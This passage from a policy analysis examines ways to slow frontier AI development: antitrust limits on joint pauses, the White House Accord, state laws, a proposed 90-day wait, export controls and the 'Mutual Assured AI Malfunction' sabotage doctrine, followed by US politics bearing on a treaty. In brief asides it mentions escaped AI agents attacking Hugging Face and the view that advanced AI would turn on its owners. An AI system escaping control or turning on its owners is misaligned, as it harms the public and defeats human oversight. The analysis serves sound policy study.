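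|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Low | Very little |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can order pauses | Moderate | Somewhat |
| The companies sign a formal agreement with each other | High | More, if they can verify it |

Competitors can trust a pause more if it includes notifications, inspections and penalties. But those terms are also the best evidence in court that the companies made an agreement.

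Arguing that the pause was for safety might not help. American engineers once defended a ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would lead to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected that defense. Felstead accepts that a court might be more sympathetic when the danger is a catastrophe. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages, and could reasonably advise against joining the pause.

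Officials have been more relaxed about sharing safety information. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division has invited laboratories to bring him their concerns, and pointed to a 2014 policy that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the policy may not cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel* reports that the government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026.

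Koenig's (2026) *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that by early October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson had already said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want an exemption and new regulations at the same time. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to a few companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver" (The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

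On 18 September four AI chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, claiming that a joint slowdown would give them less for their money. The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking 'safer AI'* reports that the plaintiffs rely on Amodei's essay, the other executives' replies and the employees' July letter. Publicly agreeing with an essay seems weak evidence of a conspiracy, but the case gives the companies a reason to be careful about what they promise each other.

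Felstead prefers a law that orders every frontier developer to stop at certain capability thresholds. Developers would not be conspiring by obeying it, and the public would have some control over its terms. He thinks Congress is unlikely to pass such a law soon.

### Rules at home

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the closest the Trump administration has come to a general rule. Trump signed the one-page document on 29 September with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, particularly for cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking. An internal team and then an outside auditor would check those controls, and a committee of the company's board would oversee the results. *Trump's AI Accord*, published by Mondaq, explains that the document is voluntary, sets no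 penalties and puts no federal agency in charge.

On 3 December the companies that signed the Accord met officials and set the first deadlines. They agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have their board committees meet by the end of January. A federal task force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI around the same time. When the Accord was signed, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force.

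None of this limits how fast a company can develop AI. A company could hire the auditor, hold the board meeting and, the next day, start a training run ten times larger than its last one. The auditor might find a problem that persuades the company to wait, but the company would still make the decision.

The administration has imposed stricter delays. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended two of its best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers after officials decided it had similar capabilities to the Anthropic models. Fortune reported that officials did this with few rules and little transparency. These episodes show that the US government can stop a release within days. But they limited access to the models and did not stop the companies from training better ones,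 and companies cannot plan around decisions that follow no published standard.

State laws mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to report serious incidents and publish how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar requirements from January 2027. These laws could slow a company that would be embarrassed to publish a poor safety plan. But according to thezvi, Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy the California law and kept another as its real policy. Keeping two frameworks isn't necessarily dishonest, but it shows how easily companies can treat a reporting duty as paperwork.

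The European Union's AI Act is stronger because the European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a dangerous general-purpose model from the European market. That could delay a release and cost the developer a lot of money, but the developer could still use the model in California to build its successor.

#### A speed limit on self-improvement

A law could limit how soon a company may use a new model for AI research. Amodei (2026) proposes such a limit in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, as part of an outline for federal legislation. According to Diario TI, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop later frontier models, except for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also block training if a model's capabilities passed a threshold without matching improvements in safety. Amodei does not suggest values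 for the thresholds.

Suppose a takeoff would take 18 months and involve six generations of models, each building the next. A 90-day wait after every generation would add about 18 months, doubling its length. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would add only 12 weeks. Both estimates are generous, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited, and a company might release many small improvements, each too small to trigger a wait. Regulators would also need to see inside the laboratory to know what the new model was doing.

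Some critics think this is not nearly enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence instead, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Either law would apply to all American developers at once, so a careful company would lose ground only to foreign competitors. Amodei wants to combine domestic rules with export controls because those competitors would include companies in China.

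### Keeping a lead so that the leader can wait

Export controls are meant to let American developers slow down without losing their lead. Suppose American developers are six months ahead of Chinese ones, and both normally advance at the same speed. If the Americans halve their speed for a year, they make six months' progress while the Chinese make twelve, and the lead is gone. If controls also cut the Chinese developers' speed by a quarter, they make only nine months' progress, and the Americans finish the year three months ahead.

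The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and it tightened the rules again in November 2026. Amodei wants to keep those limits, along with limits on chipmaking equipment, and to strengthen protection for the models themselves. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants measures against unauthorised *distillation* (training a model on the answers of a better one).

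Controls have some advantages. They are the only one of these methods that already slows a foreign rival without its consent, and the United States can impose them without trusting anyone. Trump is also more likely to accept a slowdown that keeps the American lead. He reportedly rejected Amodei's plan on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

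But security may matter more to the plan than chips. If a follower learns as much from the leader as Gan assumes, taking away its chips would slow only a small part of its progress, at least at first. A thief who copies a finished model's weights gets the result of months of training without needing the chips used to train it.

The American lead is also too short to provide the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, since the AI Futures Project estimates it at four to eight months. Nothing requires companies to use that time for safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic are racing each other as well as China, so neither can use the national lead to wait unless the other waits too. Without a domestic law or a lawful agreement, export controls might just give American companies more time to race each other.

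#### Does it make the rivalry worse?

China's suspicion of Amodei's plan has some basis, since he would combine a slowdown with export controls. The state-run *Global Times*, quoted by Alberto, accused him of relying on "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Outside China, The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* made a similar criticism of an essay he published in June.

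The controls could also backfire. A Chinese government that cannot rely on American chips will spend more on making its own. Once it succeeds, the United States will no longer be able to slow China by withholding chips, and a treaty will be harder to verify because the supply chain will be less concentrated. If Beijing also believes that the United States intends to use its lead to stay ahead permanently, it will have more reason to steal models or take risks to catch up.

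Supporters can answer that China was trying to make its own chips long before 2022, and that a government that is behind may be more willing to bargain. The second point depends on China believing it could gain something by bargaining. American officials say they want to maintain the lead, and so far have not said what China could do to get the controls relaxed.

### The threat of sabotage

A harsher way to restrain a rival is to threaten its AI projects directly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that this threat already exists and calls it "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

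*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, argues that no great power would stand by while a rival built an AI that gave it permanent dominance, or that might escape and harm everyone. A government that saw such a project coming could first spy on it, then secretly corrupt its training runs, then openly attack its computers, and finally bomb its data centres. Since each side knows the other could do this, the paper argues, neither should race to superintelligence. To make the threat more stable, it proposes that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, and build data centres away from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

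Critics have raised three main problems. Governments may not know when to act, because progress towards superintelligence is gradual and much of it happens in software. Sabotage may not work, because companies save copies of their models during training, and wiping one data centre's computers might delay them by only a few days. An attack on a nuclear-armed country could also start a war, as could the strikes that the MIRI draft would allow.

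Supporters reply that deterrence has never needed a perfectly clear line. Nuclear powers have often been vague about what would make them retaliate, and a government might be cautious because it doesn't know how far it can go. Some warning signs would also be hard to hide, such as AI taking over most of a large laboratory's research. Sabotage could remove a project's lead by delaying it for several months, even if it didn't destroy the project permanently.

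The nuclear comparison is weakest on timing. A country can retaliate after a nuclear attack if some of its missiles survive, so it can wait until it is sure. Sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, which pushes a frightened government to strike early, on poor evidence, and its rival to hide and fortify its data centres.

No government is publicly known to have sabotaged a frontier training run. The closest precedent is the virus that damaged Iran's nuclear programme. By most estimates it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, and Iran later installed many thousands more.

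Escaped agents like those that attacked Hugging Face add a newer danger, because officials expecting sabotage would probably mistake an accident for it. A government relying on this sort of deterrence would badly need a working incident channel.

### Which of these could lead to an agreement?

| | Does it slow a foreign rival? | Can outsiders check it? | Could it help create a treaty? |
|---|---|---|---|
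| Company restraint | No | Partly, if evaluators get enough access | Yes, by training evaluators and showing that a slowdown is possible |
| Domestic rules | No | Yes, if the law gives inspectors access | Yes, since another country could adopt the same rules |
| Export controls and security | Yes, for now | Partly, though smugglers and thieves hide | Only if the United States offers to relax them |
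| Threat of sabotage | Perhaps, at the risk of war | An open attack is visible, but the reason for it may not be | Perhaps, if fear leads both sides to accept inspections |

The methods that could slow China are also the most likely to make it distrust the United States. Company restraint and domestic rules are much less likely to cause distrust, but they don't restrict China's AI development. The United States could use both approaches, protecting its lead with export controls while a domestic law made its own companies slow down. It could then offer to relax the controls if China adopted the same law and let outsiders check compliance.

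A rule such as the 90-day wait would suit this kind of offer, because each country could pass it separately and use its own regulators, without accepting a global institution. It would be hard to check that a Chinese or American laboratory was not using its newest model for research during the wait, because such use is much less visible than a large training run. Resident evaluators could check this better than satellites, but so far they work only in companies that invited them.

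## What could change Washington's position?

The United States will negotiate limits on AI development only if its president wants to, because Congress can't open talks for him. President Trump might change his mind under pressure from voters, advisers or the AI industry, or after a serious accident. His successor, who takes office on 20 January 2029, might need less persuading. Before then, the most likely cause of a change seems to be a frightening accident that adds to existing public concern. But past crises have led to arms races as well as treaties.

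### Do voters want a slowdown?

Most Americans want AI companies to slow down or pause work on powerful systems. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults published on 30 September, gave respondents four options for what American AI companies should do. Forty-seven per cent chose slowing down, and 30 per cent chose stopping work on powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. Another 14 per cent preferred the current pace and 5 per cent a faster one, according to Elbalad News' *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that 64 per cent of respondents to an Associated Press-NORC poll a week later said AI was developing too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans.

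Public support for slowing AI depends on how pollsters describe the risk of falling behind. In a Fox News poll of registered voters, eight in ten preferred a careful approach to AI and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, according to Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*. But few people will say they are against being careful. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports on a September 2026 Politico poll whose wording made the risk plainer. In that poll, 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind.

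CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a poll of 2,051 adults taken from 16 to 18 September. Most wanted to slow AI development without stopping it, and also to stay ahead of China.

A treaty would require China to slow down too, so people who dislike falling behind would probably find it easier to accept than a unilateral slowdown, provided they believe China would comply. Recent polls on such an agreement seem to be scarce, although they would be very useful to a negotiator.

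Support for a complete ban is also uncertain, because people who oppose superintelligent AI may not want to outlaw it. Over half of voters in an October study opposed companies building it (Mousicos, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, 2026). But in a June poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, voters preferred required safeguards to both a ban and no regulation (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026).

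### Did AI decide the midterm elections?

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, and AI as an issue probably helped them. Exit polling cited by the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* found that 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or a major factor in their decision. Forty-three cities also voted to restrict data centres, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

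But the exit poll combined two issues, and a voter who blames a data centre for a higher electricity bill has no particular reason to want a treaty with China. Other subjects also mattered more. Axadle's *Democrats win the US House, taking full control of Congress* attributes the result to inflation, the war in Iran and corruption. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, said "we won on affordability", as quoted in Bangladesh Chronicle's *US midterm results*.

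Campaign spending is also weak evidence of what voters want. Public First, which favours stricter AI rules and has received money from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 won. But NDTV Profit points out that many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so its higher win rate is little evidence of voters' views on AI.

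### What could the new Congress do?

The Democrats have large majorities, but not large enough to override a veto, and Trump has promised to veto whatever they pass. Friedman (2026), in *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*, counted at least seven Senate gains and cited a projection of at least 258 House seats. An override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 32 House Republicans and 13 Republican senators. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to reach a final vote.

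Some Republicans might help change Washington's position. Senator Josh Hawley has said that AI is "working against the working man". Nearly a third of the roughly 370 AI measures introduced in state legislatures in 2026 came from Republican-controlled chambers, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026), a paper from the Hoover Institution at Stanford. But regulating chatbots for children is much easier to agree on than limiting the country's most valuable companies.

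Congress could prepare for a treaty without waiting for Trump. It could use the annual defence bill, which presidents find hard to refuse, to fund research on verifying compliance. When Trump vetoed the bill in December 2020, Congress overrode him.

A domestic law could also come before an international agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026). This would give Congress a much larger role, since it can limit American companies but cannot negotiate with Xi. The law would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

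The new Congress could also make talks harder if it pushes for stricter chip controls.

#### Waiting for the next president

Trump cannot run again, and Americans will choose his successor on 7 November 2028. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator whom some see as a possible candidate, used his November victory speech to attack "tech titans" who build bunkers while warning that their own AI could cause extinction. A president elected on that message might seek limits on AI, though candidates often promise more arms control than they deliver.

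Waiting for the next president could take too long. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, shortly before the inauguration. If he is right, the new president would have to negotiate during a takeoff. Many experts expect much slower progress, in which case a treaty signed in 2030 could still be early enough.

### Who has Trump's ear?

Trump's advisers disagree about China, but mostly over chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, want tighter export controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department writes the rules, prefers looser ones, according to *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reported that Trump had approved action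 three times while Lutnick held it up.

The dispute became public in November, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned during a scandal over suspected Chinese espionage. Bessent wanted a full investigation, but Trump helped put Huang back in charge within about ten days, according to Raw Story's *Cracks emerge in Trump's Cabinet as Nvidia CEO's return blindsides China hawks* (2026).

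Neither side is arguing for a limit on American developers. But Bessent, who leads the talks with China, takes the danger seriously. Ferguson quotes him warning that someone could use AI to create something "10 times worse than Covid". Lutnick's side is more willing to sell chips, which China would probably want in return for accepting limits. An agreement might need both positions, and only Trump can combine them.

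Trump has shown some willingness to bargain over things his officials call non-negotiable. In May he described a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan as a "very good negotiating chip" with China. Rubio then told lawmakers that the sales were not up for negotiation, but the package remained on hold, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump’s Advisers Are at War Over China Ahead of Xi Summit*. Officials also call chip controls non-negotiable, and Trump might bargain over those too. His willingness to do so could make an AI agreement easier to reach, though Taiwan's government has good reason to worry about what else he might trade away.

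Responsibility for AI is also spread across the government. Bessent and Lutnick share it with Michael Kratsios, who speaks for the White House on technology policy, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Gizmodo reported that in October Trump put Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". With no single official responsible, one well-placed opponent can delay or weaken a policy. In May, Trump postponed an order on voluntary model reviews after his former AI adviser, David Sacks, objected. Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June.

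### Can the industry persuade him?

AI companies have asked for more regulation than Trump wants. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, according to Reuters. Two weeks later, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council on the dangers of AI, the Associated Press reported.

Their support weakens the argument that safety rules would cripple American companies. It could also make a treaty easier to pass, since senators would face less lobbying against it. But a company that wants a single set of national rules may not want Chinese inspectors in its data centres.

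The industry's political spending has also contradicted its requests. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to Leading the Future. After OpenAI employees objected, he dropped plans to give another $25 million. The companies also have little credibility with voters, since 74 per cent of adults in the Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in the companies' leaders.

A warning can also backfire, because a leader who hears that AI could overpower everyone may decide he needs it first. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and Roosevelt responded by starting the American bomb programme.

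Trump dismissed the executives' warnings in September as part of a conspiracy, then said after the midterms that he didn't mind guardrails. The timing suggests that losing an election affected him more than hearing from experts, although he may also have been preparing for his meeting with Xi.

### Would a serious accident lead to a treaty?

History suggests that it depends on what frightens the two governments.

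| Crisis | What alarmed leaders | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic test, 1949 | A rival had caught up | The United States began a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb |
| Sputnik satellite, 1957 | A rival seemed to be ahead | More American spending on missiles and space |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | A war that neither side wanted | A hotline and a partial test ban, but also a Soviet missile build-up |
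| Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, 1979 | A rival's aggression | President Carter asked the Senate to delay an arms treaty |
| Chernobyl disaster, 1986 | An accident that spread across borders | A treaty on reporting nuclear accidents |

Fear of a shared disaster helped bring about agreements after the Cuban missile crisis and Chernobyl, while fear of a rival's progress or intentions led to more competition. An AI accident that damaged both American and Chinese banks could therefore help treaty supporters, but a Chinese model that suddenly overtook the best American ones would probably hurt them. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a surprisingly strong model in January 2025, Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry to compete harder.

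The treaty that followed the Cuban crisis also built on earlier work. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been discussing a test ban since 1958, and voters were already worried about radioactive fallout. The three governments could finish the treaty quickly because they left out underground tests, which they could not agree how to inspect. If an AI crisis happened in 2027, Washington and Beijing would have no comparable draft to work from. Officials who want to use such a crisis to reach an agreement would need to prepare the technical terms beforehand.

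Chernobyl may be the closer comparison. Only five months after the explosion, governments adopted a treaty requiring them to share information about nuclear accidents, and both superpowers signed it. But the treaty did not limit how many reactors anyone could build. The response to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face has been similar so far, with an incident channel and voluntary audits but no limit on AI development.

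A larger accident might lead governments to adopt stronger rules, but nobody should hope for one, because an AI system capable enough to frighten them into a treaty might also be hard to stop.

### Could Trump change course as Reagan did?

President Reagan is the most encouraging example for people who hope a hardliner will make a deal. He called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March 1983. Two months later the House of Representatives voted 278 to 149 for a mutual nuclear freeze, which he opposed. In December 1987 he signed the treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles, and the Senate later approved it 93 to 5. His reputation as an anti-communist made it hard for other conservatives to call him naive.

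Trump might have the same advantage. Republican senators who would reject an AI treaty from a Democratic president might accept one Trump negotiated with Xi. He also likes agreements between leaders, and he has little to lose with voters, since 67 per cent of adults already disapprove of how he handles AI.

But the comparison fails in several ways. Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years and had proposed eliminating these missiles in 1981, whereas Trump considers AI almost entirely good. Reagan also needed a willing partner. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending and agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States did, while Xi has offered no comparable concession.

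The missiles were also a small part of each arsenal, and no stock market depended on them. Major technology companies lost nearly $1 trillion in value in one day during the Nvidia scandal, according to the Los Angeles Times. Trump watches share prices closely, so he would find a limit on frontier AI much harder to announce.

One difference that favours a deal is that AI might ruin the country that builds it. Kokotajlo thinks advanced AI would probably turn on its owner under current conditions. He also thinks cooperation might look more like the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials coordinated constantly while spying on each other, than like a treaty signing. Cooperating without a treaty would avoid a difficult Senate vote, but the next president would be free to stop.

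### How likely is an agreement?

In his June 2026 paper, the historian Niall Ferguson saw "little sign" of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China, though he wants one. He doubts that Trump's style of dealmaking suits the complexity of arms control, and he fears that China may move against Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, before Washington and Beijing reach any understanding.

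Ferguson wrote before the September dialogue and the Shenzhen meeting, so there are now more signs of talks than he saw. His judgement about arms control still holds, since neither meeting produced a limit on AI development. He argues that China should want limits now because it is behind and vulnerable. But by his own account, the Soviet Union refused to discuss limits until it had caught up, and Chinese leaders could make the same choice.

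Published forecasts are rare. In an interview recorded on 27 and 28 July 2026, the team behind Plan A put the chance of that plan, "or something like it", at 5 to 20 per cent. The range is wide, the team is campaigning for the deal, and they gave no date by which it would have to happen. Since then, the midterms and the autumn talks have given some reason to raise the estimate a little, and the new chip controls have given a reason to lower it.
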